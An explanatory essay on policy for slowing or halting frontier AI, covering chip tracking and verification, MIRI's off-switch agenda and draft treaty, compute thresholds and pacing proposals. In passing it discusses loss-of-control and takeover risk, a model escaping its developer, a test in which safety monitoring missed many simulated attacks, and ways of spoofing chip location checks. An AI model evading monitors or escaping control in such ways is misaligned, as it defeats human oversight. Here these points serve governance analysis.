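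### Why both sides want verification

For moderates, compute verification would make narrow limits possible. The United States and China could agree to cap the riskiest automated research while their data centres kept serving hospitals and businesses. Companies could use the same tools to check one another, for example to confirm that none of them was training a frontier model on dangerous virology data.

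For pessimists, verification would make a halt enforceable. Barnett and colleagues compared five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI and found that all five need substantial control over compute, through chip tracking, data centre monitoring or limits on manufacturing. They want international tracking to begin soon because each year of delay will make it harder.

Verifying a halt takes much less new technology than verifying a narrow limit. An inspector can confirm that a data centre has shut down by visiting it and reading the electricity meter. It is far harder to confirm that a busy data centre is serving customers and not also training a new model. Barnett and colleagues rate crude controls at data centres, such as switching chips off or restricting the connections between them, as ready to use, but say there are no working prototypes of monitoring built into the chips. If governments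 had to act next year, they could probably verify a broad stop more easily than the selective limits moderates prefer. Moderates therefore have a stronger reason than pessimists to fund verification research now. A pessimist might even worry that good verification would lead governments to settle for limits when they should stop.

The Chip Security Act serves alignment pessimists and moderates less well than it serves its supporters in Congress. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), committee chairman Brian Mast said the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race". The June version would not apply to chips inside the United States. Any agreement with China would have to cover those chips too, because China would be very unlikely to let inspectors count its chips unless they also counted American ones.

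### Objections

A ping reveals a chip's rough distance from the server but none of the data on the chip. Some people nonetheless object to tracking as surveillance, and foreign buyers may dislike it too. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and other governments might buy from Huawei instead, though Huawei can't yet make enough chips even for China. Compute verification is more intrusive. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, but warn that this may not be possible if people learn to build dangerous AI with little computing power.

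Nvidia's slogan on the second common fear is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that lawmakers could go on to require kill switches, and cites proposals for chips that stop working properly unless the owner keeps renewing a licence. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids all three. That overstates the June text, which provides that the Act may not be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a weaker protection than a ban. Foster also plans a bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, so the worry about later laws is reasonable. But pinging a chip doesn't require a kill switch, and Congress could pass the present bill and reject a later one.

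Tampering is a more serious problem. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract a chip's key. A small device in Malaysia could then answer pings for a chip in Shanghai. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware "fingerprint", and in small tests their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy. Surprise inspections would also help, because an inspector would find the device but no chip. For export controls, a system that some smugglers can beat is still worth having if it catches many others. A halt would need a much higher standard, because a government trying to cheat would have far more money and skill than a smuggler, and more to gain.

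In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer would rather the government vet customers, supervise resellers and monitor cloud services. Those measures would deal with cases that pings can't, such as Kimi K3, but they don't replace checking whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be.

Chips already sold are the hardest to bring into the system. Engineers could add ping-based checks to many of them with a software update, but smugglers have no reason to install it. Without China's help, American intelligence agencies would have to use satellite images, heat sensors and informants to look for hidden data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimates that the American and Chinese governments, working together, could trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly from sales records and partly because large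 data centres are hard to hide.

The other 1.5% would be 15,000 chips out of every million. The project calculates that a secret programme with that share would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Fist and colleagues say training efficiency may be rising tenfold a year or more. If a secret programme could keep up that pace, its 1.5% could do as much in about 22 months as the world's whole stock of chips can do today. The estimate of a decade is plausible only if the agreement also slows research into better algorithms, and neither a registry nor a ping can detect such research.

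## Preparing the means to halt AI development (the "off switch")

A government can use registries and inspections to learn how AI chips are being used. To stop what it finds, it also needs legal power, a plan and some assurance that other countries will stop too. MIRI's Technical Governance Team calls all of this an off switch. In their 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher define it as the "technical, legal, and institutional infrastructure" for restricting dangerous AI development and deployment internationally. They would use it mainly for a halt, which they define as a global moratorium on frontier AI "until the field achieves justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". They think reaching that confidence could take decades.

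Building the off switch doesn't commit anyone to halting AI development. The switch could also allow restrictions of different scope and length, from a short pause in one kind of activity to a long ban on many.

### Kill switches for single systems

Politicians and companies use similar terms for much smaller measures. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability. Companies without it could owe up to $2 million a day, and those that defied an order up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Axios reports that the software company Salesforce already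 sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs.

A kill switch of this kind stops one system or one company's products. If Homeland Security shut down OpenAI's best model, Google and the Chinese developers would carry on. Someone also has to notice that a system needs stopping. When Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only 8 every time. MIRI's off switch would include rapid shutdown for emergencies, but Barnett and Scher consider the capacity for a long halt more important.

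### Why MIRI prefers a halt

Barnett and Scher compare four directions the world could take and rate the danger in each:

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the switch together and probably use it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | Washington races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
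| Light touch | Companies continue with little interference | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival powers keep AI weak by threatening each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They prefer a halt mainly because of the risk of losing control of AI. Under a national project or a light-touch approach, someone builds superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, and whether the builder is American hardly affects the outcome. Threats of sabotage could slow development, but only while each country can monitor its rivals' projects and disrupt them in time. A halt could give alignment researchers as much time as they need.

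These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they are probably too favourable to a halt because they assume that countries comply with it. A halt that some country was secretly breaking would deserve worse ratings. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to set up, would delay AI's benefits and is "not a complete strategy", since somebody would still have to solve alignment while it lasted.

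They expect a halt to come in stages. Governments might first have to deal with an emergency, such as a model that has escaped its developer. A pause of months or years would follow, which the United States might begin alone if its lead were large enough. That would give countries time to set up a much longer moratorium.

### What governments would need to be able to stop

Developers train a model, often modify it with further training (post-training), and then run it (inference). Barnett and colleagues want governments to be able to restrict each of these stages, because the right target depends on how far AI has advanced. If nobody has built a dangerous model yet, limiting training may be enough. Once someone has, governments would also have to control who runs it.

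Training a frontier model is the easiest part of AI development to stop, since it needs thousands of chips working together. Governments can cap the size of training runs, limit the connections between chips or cut off the supply of new ones. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so stopping it would require inspectors to check what data centres run and developers to keep the model's weights from leaking. Anyone who has the weights can also try to post-train the model into something more dangerous.

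The paper sorts the possible interventions into six groups and grades how ready the technology is:

| Group | Ready now | Needs work, or has no working prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | Moving chips into declared data centres; location checks built into chips |
| Chip manufacturing | Spotting new factories; verifiably closing existing ones | Controlling equipment and materials; confirming that new chips contain required controls |
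| Monitoring chip use | Compute thresholds; controls at data centres | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently; monitoring home computers |
| Other monitoring | Capability reports; outside evaluations; whistleblowers; espionage | Auditors inside companies; AI auditors |
| Limiting spread | Restricted access to models; limits on publishing weights | Securing weights and algorithms; models that outsiders can't modify |
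| Research | Keeping track of key researchers; telling AI models not to do algorithmic research | Defining which research to ban; monitoring researchers' work |

"Ready" here means only that no technical obstacle remains. Keeping track of key researchers gets the top grade, even though it would cause an outcry in many countries.

Controls inside chips most need a head start, because engineers have to design them and manufacturers have to build them into new hardware. Good records of existing chips also have to come early, as does secure storage for weights, since nobody can recall weights once they leak. Cruder measures could wait, because inspectors could close a data centre at short notice if they knew where it was.

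An even cruder plan in the paper is to stop making AI chips. Only a few dozen highly advanced factories would have to close, and rival countries could use satellite images and electricity use to check that they had. But existing chips would keep running, so a halt would achieve less the later it started. The paper, written in 2025, forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold within two years.

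The proposals for stopping a model that has already spread to personal computers are desperate measures, such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. The people proposing them don't know whether they would work.

### The draft treaty

In November 2025 the same team combined many of these interventions into a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would try to bring in every other country. It would treat training runs according to their size:

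| Type of training | Computing used (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Post-training of a model from before the treaty | Above 10²³ | Banned |

The proposal would ban training models with 10²⁴ FLOP or more, a hundredth of the threshold in California's disclosure law. By its count, 50 to 100 models had already passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones as large. The proposal sets the limit low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made countries scrap existing warships, as a precedent for a cap below the level already reached.

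The limits depend on how much work a cluster of chips can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and keeps them 40% busy on average:

- Together the chips perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.
- Reaching 10²⁴ takes 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The same company would need almost eight years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It could therefore break the treaty in a month with a cluster that would be unlikely to trigger the state law, so inspectors would have to monitor much smaller data centres than current laws cover.

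The treaty would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The treaty would exempt smaller clusters because 16 H100s running at 40% of capacity would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

Better algorithms would undermine that reasoning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and the same 16 chips could train it in about 22 days. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, which Fist and colleagues consider possible, the chips could do it in about 18 days after only two years. Eventually, inspectors would have to monitor home computers.

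The treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. The authors dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. The ban would need to cover a broad range of AI research, with exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

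### The argument for preparing early

For now, Barnett and Scher mainly ask governments to keep a halt possible. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

- A halt may turn out to be necessary.
- Governments could not improvise one in time.
- Preparation costs little if nobody ever uses it.
- Preparation does not itself bring the danger nearer.

A moderate can accept that a halt may be necessary without expecting one. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. Many people at the leading companies also seem to accept that governments couldn't improvise a halt. In July 2026, 1,224 of their employees signed a letter (reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) asking the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed it, and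 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Dean Ball, who wrote the 2024 transparency proposal with Kokotajlo and now works at OpenAI, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but that having no plan for one would be "negligent".

The signatories disagreed about what they were preparing for. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wanted the option of a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who writes as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.

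Bullock (2026) makes a related case for what he and Christoph Winter call "radical optionality". They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while collecting information and hiring experts, so they can regulate competently if very powerful AI arrives. Bullock thinks such steps improve security without significantly hindering innovation. His examples are whistleblower protection, reporting rules and reforms to how governments hire and contract AI experts, all much milder than anything in MIRI's treaty.

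Moderates have endorsed several components of an off switch in their own proposals, usually in a weaker form:

| Component | What moderates have proposed | What MIRI's halt would need |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Fist and colleagues want sales records collected in one place | A record of nearly every large cluster in the world |
| Verification | Fist and colleagues want a research consortium; the July letter asks for technical tools | Proof that nobody is training large models |
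| Legal authority | Amodei wants an agency that can block dangerous models | Power to stop a whole category of training and research |
| Talks with China | Fist and colleagues want talks on shared guidelines; Amodei wants attempts at coordination | A binding treaty with inspections |

A smaller version of a measure is often a useful start on the larger one. An agency that learns to inspect ten data centres will be better placed to inspect a thousand. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar progression for the United States and China, which would begin with a joint declaration and voluntary disclosures, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. They think the steps countries could take immediately include setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials and not building secret data centres.

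### Where the legal power would come from

Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether an American president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under what law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department did use export controls to block access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. Fortune (2026) describes the administration as restricting and releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. The episode suggests that officials can improvise restrictions on one American company that complies, but it gives much less reason to think they could stop training across a whole industry, let alone in China.

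*Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Amodei wants a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft before they fly. Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover large developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As described, the agency would judge models one at a time, so it could block each dangerous model without declaring a general halt.

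Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks governments should first build something more basic, a registry of frontier AI models. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she points out that the United States makes people register companies, cars and pesticides but not these models. She proposed a national registry in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large each advanced model was, what data they had used, how they had tested it and what risks they knew of, but they would not have to pass any test.

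The registry would act as an off switch because buyers would have to check it. Businesses would face penalties for using an unregistered model, just as employers do for hiring someone without permission to work. If officials suspended a model's registration, its customers would have to stop using it, and the government wouldn't need to send anyone to a data centre. Use could end perhaps within moments if customers' software checked the registry at every request. Hadfield added in her talk *Building an Off Switch for AI* (2023) that losing access to customers would discourage investors from paying for the next model.

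This design appeals to moderates because it starts as simple disclosure and officials can add requirements as they learn more. It works less well against the danger that worries pessimists most, which is a company using its best model only to build a better one. Such a company has no customers to cut off, and its investors may be willing to wait. Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check the registration of models they download and run internally. Inspectors could still use a registry to decide which companies to visit.

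### Whether preparation is really cheap

It costs little to collect chip records and maintain hotlines and a legal team. But Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the full set of measures would greatly expand government authority over AI. Tracking researchers and moving chips into monitored buildings would be burdensome long before anyone ordered a halt.

Keeping a halt possible may also require restrictions now. If a developer published the weights of a model that could do advanced AI research by itself, no later order could recall them. Barnett and colleagues consider limits on such releases essential to most of the plans they examine, but Fist and colleagues want measures that slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A moderate who supports a chip registry because it is cheap may be reluctant to restrict open models, but without that restriction the registry could become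 useless for a halt. I think this is the weakest point in the claim that everyone can support an off switch.

### Whether preparation could make things worse

Barnett and Scher note that many measures for an off switch would also help a US national project, which they consider very dangerous. Knowing where chips are and protecting algorithms from theft are useful for racing as well as stopping, so a government could build these tools for a treaty and then use them to win the race. Some measures might also speed up AI directly. For example, they consider subsidising American development because an industry concentrated in one country is easier to control, but warn that this could accelerate progress.

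Companies that expect a halt might also rush to finish their largest training runs before it starts, and governments might hide chips before inspectors arrive to count them. These risks don't rule out preparing for a halt, but they favour starting with records and inspections rather than announcing a date for future limits.

Politicians might also use preparation as a substitute for action by funding a verification programme, saying they had dealt with the problem and letting development continue. Soares called the July letter decent "by the standards of 2024" but complained that it played down the danger. Asking only for preparation attracts more allies for MIRI but makes the matter sound less urgent than MIRI believes it is. Scher and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait in any case, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and controls become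 more intrusive once a dangerous model exists.

### Abuse of the power to halt

People who fear government power have good reason to worry about an off switch. Officials could spare favoured companies, or use the monitoring of researchers against political opponents. Bullock concedes that a libertarian might fear that agencies given new regulatory capacity would imagine problems to use it on. Barnett and Scher admit that an off switch could serve authoritarian ends, and want several countries to control it under rules that bind them equally. Scher and colleagues argue that going without one would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first aligned superintelligence.

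That comparison is convincing if superintelligence is the likely alternative, but less convincing to a moderate who prefers a regulator with narrower powers and courts to check it.

Under the draft treaty, the director could tighten the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council that governs the treaty approved it. At first the council would consist only of the United States and China, and each could veto changes. The veto protects both countries from new restrictions, but it also lets either one keep the existing limits in place even if the other's scientists became convinced that alignment was solved.

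Leaving the treaty would also be difficult, because a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. From MIRI's point of view, an easy exit would defeat the treaty's purpose. A moderate who wants a pause that ends when the evidence improves may object to these clauses more than to any other part of the treaty.

### Countries outside the agreement

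Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. The treaty would therefore restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out and sanction those that broke its rules. If that failed, members could disrupt a project by other means.

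The AI treaty's proponents note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. If members of the AI treaty attacked a country's data centres to stop it from doing the same with AI, they could start a war, so the "low" rating for war in Barnett and Scher's table looks optimistic. The proponents also admit that fear of a secret project could lead governments to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves. An off switch doesn't have to work perfectly to be worth having, but a halt that lasted decades would give cheats a long time to succeed.

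### The missing political will

Barnett and Scher say the hardest part of building an off switch is persuading the people in power, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger, since "even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough". Amodei's example suggests it is not, since he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25% and still opposes a general halt. Convincing leaders that AI is dangerous would help to build an off switch, but to get them to use it, MIRI would also have to convince them that careful development won't work.

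## When to slow or stop: where agreement on preparation ends

Amodei and MIRI could both use a chip registry and data centre inspections, but at very different times. Any plan to slow or stop AI has to specify what triggers action, who decides, what stops, for how long, and what ends the restriction. Five proposals differ widely on these questions, and some leave several of them open.

### The employees' letter

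The letter "Pacing the Frontier" leaves open almost all of the questions about when to slow or stop. It came out on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said that no company or country wants to slow down alone, so society may need "the option to buy time". Mowshowitz points out that they were asking for preparation, not a slowdown now.

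The open wording let people who might want an indefinite ban sign alongside people who would oppose one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks this will cause trouble because nobody knows what pacing would involve. Opponents can accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that would never arrive. He expects governments to try pacing before long and to choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one.

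### Amodei's speed limit

In September Amodei called for outside evaluators and for coordination between companies and governments. His November outline for a law is more specific, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of its main provisions:

- Risk assessments: a company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
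- Outside testing: government agencies or organisations they license test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators: outsiders with roughly an employee's access check whether the company's precautions are adequate.
- A speed limit: for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
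- Capability thresholds: the government can block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He still rejects a general pause.

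Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei said the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

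Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

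### Thresholds, a moving ceiling and an open-ended halt

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to write risk thresholds. If automated research crossed one, nothing would stop automatically. The government and companies would only have to consider moving resources away from that research.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies start shifting computing power away from research that makes AI more capable now. Companies would log what their chips do, an independent auditor would check the figures, and this research could use no more than 15% of a company's compute. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to arrange something more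 durable.

The AI Futures Project favours Plan A. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the plan as a year-by-year story of what governments should do, not a forecast of what they will do. In this story, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that each side can inspect, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Until then, companies keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together.

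According to Astral Codex Ten, in the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the greatest human experts, keep it in secure data centres and use it to work on alignment. Governments would give AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons only once they were very certain that it was aligned. Development towards superintelligence would need still stronger evidence.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to *AI 2040*, gives several reasons not to go more slowly. Treaties break down, as the New START nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia did. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware too small for inspectors to find. And while the world waits, it remains exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, which advanced AI might help prevent.

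MIRI would accept a much longer delay. The US–China agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted has no end date and would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | What stops | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing yet | Not stated | Not stated |
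| Amodei | A much stronger model, or an unacceptable risk | A government agency | Use of the new model to improve later ones; training, use or release of dangerous models | 60–90 days at first; no fixed limit for dangerous models | The wait runs out, or safety catches up |
| Fist and colleagues | A risk threshold set in advance | Government and companies | The riskiest automated research | Depends on the guidelines | Depends on the guidelines |
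| AI Futures Project, Plan A | A US–China deal, then a shared capability ceiling | Both governments | Training above the ceiling | Until about 2040 | Strong evidence that alignment works |
| Scher and colleagues | An international agreement, with no further warning needed | A coalition led by the US and China | Large training runs and dangerous research | Possibly decades | Justified confidence that progress is safe |

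### Whether Plan A and a shutdown differ yet

The AI Futures Project calls MIRI's agreement Plan S, and people disagree about whether anyone needs to choose between the two plans now.

The best argument for postponing the choice is that both plans begin the same way. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate either plan. Both plans need a deal between the United States and China, a count of the world's chips, and inspectors in data centres. Someone who prefers a shutdown and someone who prefers Plan A would therefore ask Congress for much the same things in 2027. Arguing about what to do in 2035 could lose them allies they need now.

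The best counterargument is that a treaty would have to settle some of the differences immediately. Plan A keeps chip factories running and makes most AI research public, whereas MIRI would restrict dangerous research. If a later halt depended on keeping efficient methods from spreading, nobody could withdraw what had already been published. Some supporters of a shutdown also want to close the factories and destroy the machines that make advanced chips, so that the race couldn't resume at full speed if the deal collapsed. If Plan A's deal collapsed in 2036, both countries would already have AI as capable as the best human experts and many more chips to run it on.

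Plan A's supporters reply that openness would weaken the race for new methods. They add that governments would steer companies towards larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because inspectors can monitor only the training runs. A shutdown has its own weakness, because a country that hid 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage if the rest of the world had stopped, whereas it would gain little if everyone had advanced AI.

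The plans also differ if negotiations fail. Lifland would then have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and try to slow China down. MIRI could hardly accept that, because it expects disaster no matter who builds superintelligence first. So the two camps can campaign together for a pause and for talks, but they would disagree once negotiators began drafting an agreement or gave up.

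### A model that passes its tests

Suppose a company trains a model for its own use. The model passes every safety test and doubles the pace of the company's research.

Nothing in the employees' letter would apply. Amodei's speed limit probably would, because the model is much more capable than its predecessor, but his powers to block dangerous models probably wouldn't, because the tests found nothing wrong. The company would wait 60 to 90 days and then start using the model.

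The wait would delay the company by less than its full length, because researchers would carry on with the older model. Say the next model needs 12 months of research at the old pace:

- If the company uses the new model at once, it finishes in 6 months.
- If it waits 3 months, it has 9 months of work left, which takes 4.5 months at double speed, so it finishes after 7.5 months.

The three-month wait delays the company by only six weeks, and a 14-day wait would delay it by one. But the surest way to find out how much a model speeds up research is to use it for research, which the rule forbids during the wait. So the agency would have to decide whether to extend the wait before anyone had seen the doubling.

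Fist and colleagues' thresholds would matter only if CAISI had set one for the speed of research as well as for dangerous behaviour, and if the government knew about the doubling. Fist and colleagues would not require companies to publish such figures, though the CAISI staff they want inside companies might notice the doubling.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another trigger based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it receives further training. Companies would agree on "common limits" and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit, including that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training in which models learn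 to write code and solve scientific problems. If the company in the example had doubled its pace through better reinforcement learning, its model might not come near the limit.

Larsen and Dean's cap would restrict the company whatever the tests showed. In their example, a developer spends 64% of its compute on making AI more capable. Cutting that share to 15% would remove about three quarters of the compute for this work, which could outweigh the doubling.

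Under Plan A, inspectors would already know about the model, and the company could use it only if it was below the shared ceiling. MIRI's agreement would have barred the company from training it. Only the strictest proposals would restrict the company in this case, and none of them requires a model to fail a safety test first.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, Axios reported in December 2026. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company in the lead may gain from rules that make it harder to overtake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown.

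But the outline exempts companies far from the frontier, and a waiting period most burdens the company with the strongest new model. The charge applies better to the testing rules, since the largest companies would have the most expertise and money to influence those rules.

Sacks's complaint is an argument for fewer rules, but Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei's proposed law would at least give the final decision to the government. Westover fears a different kind of capture, in which companies proceed dangerously with official approval (*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, 2026).

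### Handing the lead to China

Critics of pacing also say that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. Whether that happens depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Fist and colleagues put the American lead at about eight months. Lifland expects a 60- to 90-day wait to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The United States would therefore probably keep its lead under Amodei's rule even if China didn't slow down too.

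A year's delay would use up the whole American lead if China kept its pace. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that China would slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer good algorithms to steal. That might stretch the lead by some months, but it can't cover a slowdown of many years. The critics are right about a long slowdown by the United States alone, and Lifland agrees with them, which is why he wants a deal with China. The two governments are still far from one, though Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline that they would use to report AI incidents to each other.

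### Triggers that people can argue away

Many pessimists doubt that any trigger will work. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve the model. Westover compares relying on a trigger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

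The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI companies can't tell how close they are to disaster. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that waiting 14 days per model generation would gain humanity at most 84 days over six generations. He wants companies to stop now, whether or not their rivals do. Alexander has argued against such unilateral stops.

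Westover prefers rules that need less judgement, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. A company would find it harder to dispute a model's age than a risk assessment. But it could still argue about what counts as AI research, and Larsen and Dean admit they can't precisely define capabilities research. Anthropic's wait covers models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides for now which models those are.

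Moderates can make a similar complaint about how a halt would end. MIRI's condition for ending it is justified confidence, but someone could always say that the evidence wasn't good enough yet, so the halt might never end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this risk is low because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could be so useful. She also thinks stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much. Leicht worries less that a halt would never end than that the world would resume development in a worse position than before.

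## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In one sentence, the statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It specifies no deadline, capability threshold or enforcement agency, so it avoids most of the questions that divide people who have written detailed plans for slowing or stopping AI.

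### What the sentence covers

The prohibition applies only to superintelligence. A paragraph of context above the sentence describes this as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a reprint of the institute's launch announcement, defines it less strictly, as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". A system could meet the second definition years before the first, because people might still be better at a few important tasks.

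The statement doesn't specify who should impose the prohibition. One government could ban superintelligence domestically, or many could agree on a treaty. The statement also leaves "development" undefined. The word could mean only the training run that would produce a superintelligence, in which case companies could continue their work until shortly before that run. It could also include all the research leading up to it, and companies might then have to stop much of their present work.

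Before the prohibition could be lifted, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not only that it can be. They might know of a safe method and still doubt that a company in a race would use it. Even if both conditions were met, nobody would have to lift the prohibition, because "not lifted before" sets only the earliest it could end.

### The two letters of 2023

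The institute had made a more specific demand in its March 2023 letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a Senate bill, reprints the main part of it. The letter's signers wanted all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the leading labs kept training.

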